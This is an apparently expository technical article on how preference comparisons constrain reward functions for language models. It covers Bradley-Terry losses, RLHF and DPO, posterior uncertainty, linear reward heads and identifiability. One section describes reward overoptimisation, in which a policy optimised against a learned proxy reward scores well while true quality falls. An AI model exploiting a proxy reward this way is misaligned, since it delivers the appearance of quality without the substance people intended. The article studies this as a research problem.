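# Inferring which reward functions fit a preference dataset for language models

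## Background: preference data, reward models and inference

Preference data for language models are records of choices in which a rater reads a prompt and two responses, then marks the better one. Suppose the prompt asks why the sky is blue. One response correctly explains, over three paragraphs, that air scatters short wavelengths of light more strongly than long ones. The other is a single line that wrongly attributes the color to light reflecting off the sea. The rater picks the first.

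A reward model is a function r(x, y) that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns one number. Developers fit it to many such choices so that the responses raters chose get higher numbers than the ones they rejected. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then adjusts the language model until its responses score well. But the rater gave no reason for her choice, which is consistent with a reward function that scores accuracy and also with one that scores length. Working out which reward functions are consistent with a set of choices is a problem of statistical inference, and many of the tools for it come from two older lines of research, inverse reinforcement learning and inverse reward design.

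Learning rewards from comparisons began outside language. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), raters watched pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and marked which they preferred, or marked the two as equal or impossible to compare. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. The team first fine-tuned the model on example responses written by about 40 contractors. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a six-billion-parameter reward model on the rankings. Finally, the team trained the language model against that reward model using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm.

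A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons, but these are far from independent. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data, so they had to group the comparisons by prompt instead. The number of comparisons in a preference dataset therefore tends to overstate how much evidence it contains.

### The Bradley-Terry model and the preference loss

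Nearly all of this work assumes the Bradley-Terry model of choice. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, each item i has a hidden strength p_i > 0, and a judge prefers i to j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as the exponential of a reward gives

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

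where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)) is the logistic function. The difference in rewards is the margin. A margin of 0 means an even chance, a margin of 1 means 73% and a margin of 2 means 88%. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way: the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

Training picks the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. Equivalently, it minimises the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the N comparisons:

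L = −(1/N) Σ log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

A pair that the reward model ranks correctly by a margin of 2 adds 0.13 to the sum, a tie adds 0.69, and a pair ranked incorrectly by a margin of 2 adds 2.13. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin has size 1 − σ(margin), so pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little influence on it.

The loss depends only on the differences between responses' scores, so adding ten points to every score leaves it unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and they shifted the scores to make the contractors' example responses average 0.

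### From a reward to a policy

A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. Here the policy is the language model itself, which assigns a probability π(y | x) to each response. RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The reference policy π_ref is usually the model before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π_ref.

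This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, put to work:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) over all responses and makes the probabilities add to one. To see why, solve the formula for r and substitute it into the objective. For each prompt the objective becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_opt). The policy has no effect on the first term, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π_opt.

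When β is small, the exponential turns small differences in reward into large differences in how often the optimal policy produces each response. Suppose the reference model produces two responses equally often and their rewards differ by 1. With β = 1, the optimal policy produces the higher-reward response about 2.7 times as often as the other. With β = 0.1, the ratio is about 22,000. The exponential also applies to errors in the reward, so two reward models that differ slightly on some response can lead to very different policies.

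Nobody can compute Z(x) by summing over every possible text, so developers approximate the optimum, using either PPO or direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues. DPO writes the reward as β log(π / π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels from every margin, so DPO can train the policy directly on the comparisons, with the reward function left implicit.

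The simplest approach, best-of-n sampling, requires no further training of the language model. It draws n responses from the reference model, scores each with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. Researchers have usually taken its KL divergence from the reference to be log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for n = 1,000. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this expression is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, for which the true divergence never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69), however large n is. The formula is close when every response is so improbable that n draws rarely repeat one, which is probably normal for long answers.

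### Reward overoptimisation

A learned reward is a proxy for the reward people intended. When the proxy is optimised far enough, the intended reward starts to fall, which is called reward overoptimisation. Measuring this effect requires knowing the intended reward, which is expensive to get from human raters. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of human raters. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller proxy models on those labels, then optimised against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

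The gold score rose and then fell as d, the square root of the KL divergence, increased. It followed d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling, which peaks at d = a/(2b), and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning, with a and b fitted to the data. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from runs with n up to 1,000, and it still held when they checked it at n = 60,000. More comparisons raised the gold scores and reduced their later fall, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance.

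Ouyang and colleagues added the KL penalty to limit overoptimisation. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, it acted like early stopping and did not increase the gold reward reached at a given divergence, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings. Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula fits DPO-style methods too, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score.

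*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a ceiling on the gain in true reward that grows like √min{log M, K}, where M is the number of preference comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K passes roughly log M, increasing it further does not raise the ceiling. The ceiling also rises very slowly with more data, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √log M by about 40%.

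They tested the dependence on M over exactly that range, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The square-root-of-log curve fitted well, while growth proportional to M or √M fitted badly. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for this particular curve. The theory also treats the true reward of each response as an independent draw, so a comparison carries no information about responses outside the dataset. Real reward models are useful because they generalise to such responses, and overoptimisation happens where they generalise wrongly.

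### Noise, ignorance and the posterior

One reason a reward model can be unsure about a pair of responses is that raters disagree. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and their reward models predicted the choices of the contractors whose labels they were trained on 72.4% of the time. When Aouad and colleagues drew labels at random from the Bradley-Terry model, 33.6% of the labels favoured the response with the lower gold score. More data averages this noise out but does not make the next rater's choice more predictable.

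The other reason is epistemic uncertainty, meaning ignorance of the reward function itself, which more data could reduce. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing ways of measuring this uncertainty, attributes it to training on a finite sample from the huge domain of natural language. An ordinary reward model's output doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of uncertainty. A predicted preference of 50% may mean that raters split evenly on such pairs, or that the training data contained nothing like them. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of reward models that output a single score.

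Bayesian inference keeps the two apart. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over reward functions before anyone has looked at the data. The likelihood is the probability of the recorded choices under a given reward function, and under the Bradley-Terry model it is the product of σ(margin) over all comparisons. Multiplying prior by likelihood and rescaling gives the posterior, the distribution over reward functions once the data are in:

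P(r | data) ∝ P(r) × Π σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

The Bradley-Terry model represents noise in the choices through σ, while the spread of the posterior represents epistemic uncertainty. The modeller chooses where to place the prior. Bayesian versions of Bradley-Terry usually place it on the scores, but *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) places one on the preference probability of each pair.

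In the sky example, suppose the accuracy reward and the length reward each have a prior probability of one half, and both give the rater's choice a margin of 2. Both likelihoods are then 0.88, so the posterior stays at one half each. A thousand more pairs in which the accurate answer is also the longer one, with equal margins under both rewards, would not change it. Suppose the rater then picks a short correct answer over a long mistaken one, and this choice has a margin of +2 under the accuracy reward and −2 under the length reward. The likelihoods are 0.88 and 0.12, so this single comparison moves the posterior to 0.88 for the accuracy reward and 0.12 for the length reward.

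### What IRL and IRD observe

The methods for inferring rewards were mostly developed for agents that act step by step, and they use the vocabulary of the Markov decision process. This models an environment using states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next after each action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a discount that makes later rewards count for less. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions produced when an agent acts in the environment. A feature is a measured property of a state or a response used to compute the reward, such as the type of terrain under a robot. For a language model, the features are usually the numbers in its final hidden state.

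Language fits this scheme in more than one way. Ouyang and colleagues treated a whole response as one action, after which the episode ends. One can also treat each token as an action. The transitions are then deterministic, since the next state is just the text so far plus the new token.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* assumes the behaviour is optimal and first characterises all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. Later methods allow for mistakes by the demonstrator, but all need some assumption about how a reward leads to behaviour.

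Inverse reward design (IRD) infers the reward function a designer really wanted from the one they wrote. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats the written function, called the proxy reward, and the environment the designer had in mind as the observations. As *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) puts it, designers tend to choose proxies that lead to high true utility in the training environment. A proxy is therefore good evidence about what its designer wanted in that environment, but poor evidence about situations that never came up.

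Standard reward-model training returns one reward function, the one at which the optimiser happened to stop. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that several reward functions often fit equally well even with unlimited data, and that this is harmless if they all lead to the same result in use. For example, adding an amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the optimal policy. But the difference between rewarding accuracy and rewarding length matters when best-of-n sampling picks from a thousand candidates and some of them are long and wrong. The open questions are which other reward functions fit a given set of comparisons as well as the one that training returned, and when using one of them instead would change what the language model does.

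## The reward head and the weights that fit the comparisons

A reward model is usually a language model with a reward head in place of its last layer. The original layer turns the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, whereas the reward head turns it into a single number. The head is a tiny part of the network, but it is the part for which one can work out exactly which weights fit the raters' comparisons.

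### From tokens to a reward

To score a response, the software joins the prompt and the response into one sequence and puts a special end-of-sequence token after them. The network keeps a vector for every token, and each layer updates these vectors using the tokens that came earlier. The vector that leaves the last layer at a chosen token, after a final normalisation step, is the final hidden state h. The reward is

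r(x, y) = w·h(x, y) + b,

where w has one weight for each component of h. The constant b cancels from every margin. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of two open reward models that Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, took apart, w has 4,096 components.

Although the reward is linear in h, h is a highly nonlinear function of the text. Nadaf split h into the contributions from each part of the network, and compared each part's share of the reward with the effect of replacing that part's output with its output on the other response. The two measures disagreed, with an average rank correlation of −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for the other model, ArmoRM. So w shows how the reward depends on the hidden state, but not which part of the network is responsible for a preference.

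Each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole response. The default design in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* therefore uses the last token that isn't padding (filler that makes the sequences in a batch equally long). An error of a few positions can change the reward substantially. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) applied the head at every token of one short summary. The values lay between about −7 and −2 for most of the text, then rose to 0.24 at the closing question mark and 0.65 at the end-of-sequence token. Training had compared only the values at the end, so the earlier ones mean little.

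Some designs instead average the hidden states of all the response's tokens, which seems to make little difference. In *You Only Judge Once*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured an average accuracy of 64.8% with the last token and 64.6% with the mean, over six benchmarks of responses about images and video. Their model processes several responses in one pass, so the result may not carry over to ordinary reward models. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) also tried a head on the mean, to test whether dependence on intermediate tokens explains why DPO's implicit rewards generalise worse than explicit ones. It found that this dependence does not explain the difference. A reward computed from the mean is still linear in w, so the geometry below applies unchanged.

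Heads can also be more complicated than one vector. Yang and colleagues preferred a small two-layer network, though it scored only slightly higher than a linear head (64.8% versus 64.0%). ArmoRM has one weight vector for each of 19 objectives and mixes them in proportions that depend on the prompt, so it has no single w.

### Training the head or the whole network

Huang and colleagues draw the head's initial weights from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√(d + 1), where d is the number of components of h. Hong and colleagues use the same rule. For d = 4,096 the standard deviation is about 0.016, so if the components of h are around 1 in size, the untrained head produces rewards that vary by about 1.

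The head's random starting weights can matter more than one would expect. Huang and colleagues trained the whole network for one pass over 92,858 comparisons in batches of 64, or about 1,450 steps, at a learning rate of 0.000003. Their optimiser, AdamW, moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate in each step, so no head weight can have moved much more than 0.004, about a quarter of its typical starting size when d is 4,096. The head must have kept nearly the same random direction, while the rest of the network learned to separate good and bad responses along it.

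The alternative is to freeze the network and train only w, which is called a linear probe. This takes little compute, since each hidden state can be computed once and stored. But the network was not trained to make its hidden states separate good responses from bad ones. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović (2024) raised this problem in *Would I Lie To You?*, where they proposed Direct Preference Heads. They gave a 551-million-parameter language model a reward head so that it could rank its own candidate answers without reinforcement learning. The reward was f(h)·w, and they tried three choices of f: leaving h unchanged, a single trained layer, and a larger feed-forward block, which worked best. They also trained the rest of the network, with a penalty that grew as its parameters moved away from their original values.

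How much freezing the network reduces accuracy depends heavily on the dataset. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), linear probes picked the preferred response about 75–80% of the time on Nectar, whose rankings come from GPT-4, but only 58–62% on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. The final layer is not always the best one to probe. On one small model, accuracy peaked around layer 15.

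The same paper suggests that the probes on HH-RLHF are close to the limit set by noise, because raters there agree on only about 63% of pairs. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a predictor can be right more often than two raters agree. If every pair divides raters 75 to 25, two random raters agree 62.5% of the time, but a predictor that always picks the majority's choice is right 75% of the time. If instead a quarter of the pairs are unanimous and the rest are coin flips, agreement and the best possible accuracy are both 62.5%. The actual limit could be anywhere between these two accuracies. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) gives some reason to think it is above 63%. On HH-RLHF, with a different frozen model, a linear probe reached 61.5% and a small nonlinear network 64.9%.

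One compromise is to train the whole network, freeze it, and then study w. *RewardUQ* found that methods with a frozen network did much better when the network had already been trained as a reward model, in this case on about 26 million pairs. The features then reflect those earlier comparisons, so any remaining uncertainty about w is conditional on those features.

### Each comparison rules out half of the directions

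Suppose the network is frozen. For each comparison, let u be the hidden state of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. A weight vector w ranks the pair as the rater did exactly when w·u > 0. These vectors form a half-space, the region on one side of the hyperplane through the origin perpendicular to u. The consistent set is the intersection of the half-spaces from all the comparisons.

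This region is a convex cone. If w is in it, so is w multiplied by any positive number, since that changes the size of the margins but not their sign. If two vectors are in it, so is their sum.

A two-feature example shows how this works. Its three comparisons have feature differences (2, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 3), and we measure the direction of w as an angle anticlockwise from the first axis.

| Feature difference u | Directions of w that agree | Margin for w = (2, 1) | Margin for w = (1, 0) |
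|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | −63.4° to 116.6° | 5 | 2 |
| (1, −1) | −135° to 45° | 1 | 1 |
| (−1, 3) | 18.4° to 198.4° | 1 | −1 |

Only directions between 18.4 and 45 degrees satisfy all three comparisons. The one with difference (2, 1) adds no constraint, because (2, 1) equals 3.5 × (1, −1) plus 1.5 × (−1, 3). Any w with positive margins on those two pairs also has a positive margin on this one. A comparison is redundant whenever its feature difference is a sum of positive multiples of other comparisons' differences, so a dataset can grow much larger without shrinking the cone.

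Suppose the hidden state of a new response A minus that of another new response B is (1, −2). Weight vectors below 26.6 degrees rank A higher, and those above it rank B higher. Both kinds agree with every choice the raters made, but an ordinary reward model would still return one w and a definite ranking.

With thousands of features the picture is the same, except that there may also be directions in which no comparison limits w at all.

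### Replacing the constraints with a likelihood

A half-space constraint treats the rater's choice as certain, so one mistaken choice can permanently exclude the right weights. The Bradley-Terry likelihood, now the product of σ(w·u), stays above zero even when the weights rank a pair against the rater's choice. For w = (2, 1), the margins are 5, 1 and 1, and the likelihood is 0.993 × 0.731 × 0.731, or about 0.53. For w = (1, 0), which ranks the pair with difference (−1, 3) against the rater's choice, it is 0.881 × 0.731 × 0.269, or about 0.17. The data therefore favour (2, 1) by about three to one but don't rule out (1, 0). A weight vector of zero, which gives every choice a probability of one half, has a likelihood of 0.125.

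The direction of w determines how it ranks responses, and its length, which did not matter for the cone, now determines how predictable the raters are assumed to be. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) makes this explicit by dividing the margin by a noise level, so doubling w has the same effect as halving the noise.

This is a problem when the data are separable, meaning that some w ranks every pair correctly. Multiplying (2, 1) by 2 raises the likelihood from 0.53 to 0.78, and multiplying (2, 1) by 5 raises it to 0.99. The likelihood approaches 1 but never reaches it, so no finite w maximizes it. The likelihood also approaches 1 along every other direction strictly inside the cone, including those at 20 and 40 degrees, which rank the new pair differently.

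A small set of comparisons is easy to separate. If there are no more comparisons than weights, and no feature difference is a linear combination of the others, then some w gives every pair a margin of exactly 1, even if the raters chose at random.

In practice training stops before the weights become enormous, but margins can still get large. On the benchmark pairs that Nadaf used, Skywork's average margin ranged from 4.5 for correctness to 9.4 for safety. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these margins correspond to preference probabilities of 98.9% and 99.99%. Some of that confidence is justified, since the benchmark consists mostly of pairs with a clear right answer. But both probabilities are still far above the rate of roughly 73% at which Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with each other.

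### Priors and penalties

The simplest remedy is to limit the length of w in advance, as Yao and colleagues do in their theory. When the data are separable, the best w always has the maximum permitted length, so by choosing the limit the analyst in effect chooses how confident the model will be.

A more common remedy is to add (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. When the loss is summed over the N comparisons, this is equivalent to a Gaussian prior on the weights, centred at zero with variance 1/λ, as *RewardUQ* explains. When the loss is averaged instead, the same λ gives a prior variance N times smaller. This difference is easy to miss when copying settings between programs.

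In the example, adding the penalty to the summed loss with λ = 1 gives an optimum of about (0.55, 0.51), at 43 degrees. With λ = 0.01, the optimum is about (5.1, 2.8), at 28.5 degrees. As λ shrinks further, the direction approaches 26.6 degrees, which maximizes the smallest margin for a weight vector of a given length. Both solutions give A about a 39% chance of beating B. But for the pair with difference (1, −1), which a rater judged, the predicted chance of the recorded choice is 51% with λ = 1 and 91% with λ = 0.01. The optimum is only the peak of the posterior, which a Gaussian centred there can approximate.

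Yao and colleagues instead penalise the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. This makes sense if raters care about only a few features. With Llama-3.2-1B frozen and 800 comparisons, about 90 of the 2,048 head weights (4.5%) stayed non-zero, and accuracy on new pairs was at least 3% higher than without a penalty. With fewer comparisons than weights, though, the unpenalised head probably had no finite optimum, and its result depended on when training stopped. When they trained the whole network, the penalty improved accuracy by 0.9%.

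Other methods stop the margin from growing by changing the loss for each pair. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović use label smoothing, which treats each recorded choice as though a fraction ε of raters had chosen the other way. The best margin is then log((1 − ε)/ε), or 2.2 for their ε of 0.1. Hong and colleagues add a penalty for predicted probabilities that differ from a uniform prior. With a penalty weight of 1, the best predicted probability for a recorded choice is 2/3, and with a weight of 0.1 it is 11/12. Both calculations treat each pair separately, but a single w usually can't give every pair its best margin. In the example, the w that gives margins of 2.2 to (1, −1) and (−1, 3) gives a margin of 11 to (2, 1).

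### Convexity and its loss

With frozen features, the best w is easy to find because the total loss is convex in w, so any local minimum is a global one. The loss for one comparison, log(1 + exp(−w·u)), is a convex function of the margin w·u (its curve never bends downwards), and the margin is linear in w. The penalty on ‖w‖² adds curvature in every direction, which leaves exactly one minimum, so the initial weights don't affect the answer if training runs to convergence. The absolute-value penalty also keeps the problem convex.

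Training the network as well makes the loss non-convex. In the simplest case, the network multiplies a single input difference of 1 by a trainable number a, and the head has one weight w, so the margin is w × a. The settings w = a = 1 and w = a = −1 both give a margin of 1 and a loss of 0.31. Halfway between them, at w = a = 0, the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69, but a convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

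The cone also changes during training, because each step changes the hidden states, which changes the feature differences and therefore the half-spaces. Two training runs with different random seeds produce different features, so it makes no sense to ask whether the w from one lies in the cone of the other. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume fixed features for simplicity, and most exact results about the weights of a reward head need the same assumption.

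### When raters contradict each other

If one rater prefers A to B and another prefers B to A, the data contain both u and −u. No w has a positive margin on both, so the cone is empty no matter how many other comparisons agree with each other.

The likelihood handles disagreement among raters better. If seven raters in ten prefer A, the margin that best fits their choices on that pair is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. But an empty cone doesn't guarantee a finite optimum. Suppose that in the example a fourth rater reverses the choice with difference (1, −1). Weight vectors of the form (c, c) give that pair a margin of zero and the other two pairs margins of 3c and 2c. As c grows, the likelihood approaches its upper limit of 1/4, but no finite w reaches it. If someone also reverses the choice with difference (−1, 3), the maximum becomes finite, at about (1.00, 0.42), without any prior. In general,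 there is a single finite maximum exactly when no nonzero w gives every comparison a margin of zero or more.

Several pairs can also contradict each other together. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the three feature differences add up to zero, so their margins do too and can't all be positive. No reward function of any form fits such a cycle. Yang and colleagues found many cycles in about 94,000 human judgements of answers about videos. They removed 12,962 of the 57,998 preferences in their combined graph, or 22%, to eliminate the cycles. Removing preferences this way makes the data consistent but also discards evidence of how much raters disagree.

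Even careful comparisons can contradict each other. In *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT answer 13,000 questions from the standpoint of four fields, including academia and business, and treated each field's own answer as the preferred one in that field. The academic answer to a question therefore beats the business answer in the academic comparisons and loses to it in the business ones. Each field's comparisons could have a cone of weights that fit them, but the combined data have none. Fitting one w to all the data gives such pairs a margin near zero, the same as for two answers that everybody finds equally good.

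If the network is frozen, the cone of weight vectors w that fit every pair is probably empty for current datasets. A single-vector head has 2,048 weights on Llama-3.2-1B and 4,096 on a typical eight-billion-parameter model. The preference datasets in *RewardUQ* have about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs, and Yang and colleagues trained on 436,000 examples, about a third of them with more than two ranked responses. If raters chose by coin flip, the chance that some w fits every pair would be one half with twice as many pairs as weights, or 8,192 pairs for 4,096 weights. The chance would fall quickly towards zero with more pairs. Real choices are less random than coin flips, so the true threshold is higher, but a perfect fit is unlikely with 15 or more pairs per weight and raters who disagree on a quarter of the pairs.

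One could look for the w that misranks the fewest pairs, but the number of errors is not convex in w, and minimising it is computationally intractable in general. It is more practical to keep every w whose likelihood is reasonably high, or to use the posterior. Training the whole network can make the cone non-empty again, because the hidden states can shift until even mistaken choices have positive margins, as long as they don't directly contradict other choices. A non-empty cone is then no evidence that the raters were consistent, because the network may have memorised their errors.

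## What comparisons leave undetermined

A preference dataset can leave the reward undetermined for two reasons. Some reward functions predict the same choices on every pair a rater could see, so more comparisons can't distinguish them. Others predict different choices on some pairs, but the raters judged too few of those pairs or none at all, which more labelling can fix.

### What unlimited comparisons determine

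Skalse and colleagues worked out how much ambiguity about the reward function remains even with unlimited data, for several kinds of data. They describe the ambiguity for each kind as the set of changes to a reward function that would not affect what the learner observes. For comparisons, they assume that a rater chooses between two whole trajectories according to the Bradley-Terry model, with a known noise level and each trajectory's return (its total discounted reward) as its score.

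Unlimited comparisons of every pair give the exact probability p that raters prefer one option to the other, and the difference between their returns is then log(p/(1 − p)). If raters prefer A to B 88% of the time and B to C 62% of the time, A's return is about 2 higher than B's, and B's is about 0.5 higher than C's. Repeating this for the other options determines every return, up to one constant added to all of them.

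Raters who never made mistakes would provide less information than raters who sometimes do. They would always choose A over B and B over C, which fits returns of 2.5, 0.5 and 0 as well as 100, 1 and 0. Noiseless rankings therefore determine only the order of the returns. Mistakes are informative because they become more common as the gap between two responses' returns narrows.

Skalse and colleagues warn that this result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise. Suppose raters pick the worse response 10% of the time, however large the gap is. Every margin is then 2.2, but if A beats B by 2.2 and B beats C by 2.2, A should beat C by 4.4. No Bradley-Terry reward fits these data, which determine only the order of the responses.

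If the noise level is unknown or differs between responses, a small margin could mean either similar quality or noisy judgements. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes a model that outputs both a reward and a variance. When the model learned from comparisons alone, the two outputs were strongly correlated and it performed about as well as an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Adding coarse "anchor" labels separated the two outputs.

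Demonstrations can leave even more undetermined than comparisons do. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that two different reward functions may have the same optimal policy, in which case observing that policy cannot distinguish them.

### A separate constant for every prompt

The main change that comparisons of whole trajectories can't detect is potential shaping. It replaces the reward R(s, a, s′) for moving from state s to state s′ by action a with

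R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount and Φ assigns any number to each state, except that it must be zero where an episode ends. Over a full trajectory the intermediate terms cancel, so the return changes only by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state.

If each token a language model generates is an action, the initial state s₀ is the prompt. Shaping adds the change in Φ at each token to that token's reward. Suppose a three-token response has rewards 0, 0 and 3, with no discounting. If Φ is 0 at the prompt, 2 after the first token, 1 after the second and 0 at the end, the new rewards are 2, −1 and 2. The total is still 3, so comparisons of whole responses don't determine how much reward each token earned.

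In the setting of Skalse and colleagues, raters can compare trajectories with different starting states, so Φ must have the same value at every starting state. Raters of language models almost always compare two responses to the same prompt. Φ(s₀) then cancels from every margin and can differ between prompts, so r(x, y) and r(x, y) + c(x) predict the same choices for any function c. Noiseless rankings leave even more freedom, because applying a different increasing function to each prompt's rewards preserves the rankings.

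In a linear reward head, these constants come from features that both responses share. Suppose one component of the hidden state is 1 when the prompt is in French and 0 otherwise. Both responses to any prompt have the same value, so this component of u is always zero and no comparison affects its weight. A weight of 5 would add 5 points to every response to a French prompt. Shifting all the scores by the same number, as Ouyang and colleagues did, would not remove this difference between French prompts and others.

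Other kinds of data could determine the constants. Raters could score responses on an absolute scale or compare answers to different prompts, though it is hard to judge whether a good poem is better than a good proof. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons between trajectory fragments of any length determine the reward of every possible transition, partly because raters can compare a single step with an empty fragment, whose return is zero. For a language model, raters could similarly compare each response with an empty response. But this only works if silence has the same value for every prompt, and silence is a much better reply to a request for help with a burglary than to a question about chest pain.

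### Which uses the constants affect

Adding a constant c(x) that depends only on the prompt to the reward doesn't affect the choice among answers to that prompt. In best-of-n sampling, it changes every candidate's score by the same amount. In the optimal policy for RLHF, the factor exp(c(x)/β) appears in both the numerator and the normalizer Z(x), so it cancels. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) give the general argument in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*. The probabilities for each prompt must add to one, so any change to the policy takes as much probability from some responses as it gives to others, and the constant has no effect on the resulting change in expected reward.

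The order of the rewards is enough for best-of-n sampling, but the optimal RLHF policy also depends on the size of the differences between them. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect on that policy as halving the KL penalty coefficient β, although it leaves every ranking unchanged.

Knowing the order of outcomes is also not enough to choose the best action when chance affects the outcome. Suppose a chatbot can answer a vague question immediately, for a reward of 1, or ask the user to clarify. Half of the users reply and get an excellent answer, for a reward of 3, and the rest leave, for a reward of 0. Asking is worth 1.5 on average, so it is better than answering immediately. If the excellent answer is worth 1.5 instead, the order of the three outcomes is the same, but asking is worth only 0.75, so answering immediately is better. For this reason, Skalse and colleagues exclude noiseless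 comparisons from the data sources that suffice for finding an optimal policy.

The constants cause the most trouble when a developer compares scores across prompts, for example to keep only the responses that score above some threshold or to find the prompts on which a model does worst. With the French feature above, poor French answers could pass the threshold while good English ones fail. It is safer to subtract the average score of the reference model's responses to the same prompt from each response's score, although the result measures improvement over the reference model rather than absolute quality.

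When several reward models are averaged, their constants add the same amount to every response to a prompt, so they don't affect the ranking. They can affect it when each response is given its lowest score from any model. Suppose one model gives A and B scores of 2 and 1, and another gives them 0 and 1.5. The lowest scores are 0 for A and 1 for B, so B wins. Adding 3 to both of the second model's scores changes none of its preferences, but the lowest scores are now 2 and 1, so A wins. Subtracting each model's average score for the prompt removes the effect of the constants and makes B the winner. Subtracting each model's score for A also removes it, but makes A the winner. Using the lowest score therefore requires choosing a baseline that the comparisons don't determine.

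Measures of uncertainty have the same problem. *RewardUQ* defines an uncertainty-aware reward model as one that gives upper and lower bounds for each response's reward. If these bounds come from the spread of raw scores across several models, they can be wide even when the models agree exactly on every margin.

### Directions that the comparisons don't cover

Skalse and colleagues assume unlimited data and leave finite datasets to future work. For a linear head on frozen features, though, the effect of a finite dataset is easy to derive. Suppose v is a direction in feature space with v·u = 0 for every comparison. Adding any multiple of v to w leaves every margin the same, since (w + tv)·u = w·u, so the likelihood doesn't depend on t. Under the Gaussian prior, the posterior along v is then the same as the prior, with mean zero and variance 1/λ.

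Preference comparisons don't determine how reward depends on features of the prompt alone, or on anything that never appeared in the data, such as a programming language that none of the responses used. The same problem arises in the Lavaland example in *Inverse Reward Design*, where a robot encounters lava that its designer hadn't considered.

The component of a trained head's weights w along v depends on the training method. A penalty on ‖w‖² makes this component zero at the optimum. Gradient descent without a penalty leaves it at its random initial value, because each step adds only multiples of the feature differences to w. Two heads trained this way from different random seeds can fit the data equally well but give very different scores to a response that differs along v.

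N comparisons cover at most N directions, so the 800 comparisons that Yao and colleagues used with 2,048 weights left at least 1,248 directions free. Datasets with tens of thousands of pairs may leave few directions uncovered apart from those that depend only on the prompt, but they can still cover some very thinly. Each comparison adds p(1 − p)(v·u)² to the curvature of the loss along v, where p is the predicted probability of the recorded choice. If a feature differs between the responses in 20 of 60,000 pairs, only those 20 add to the curvature along it.

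### When length and accuracy rise together

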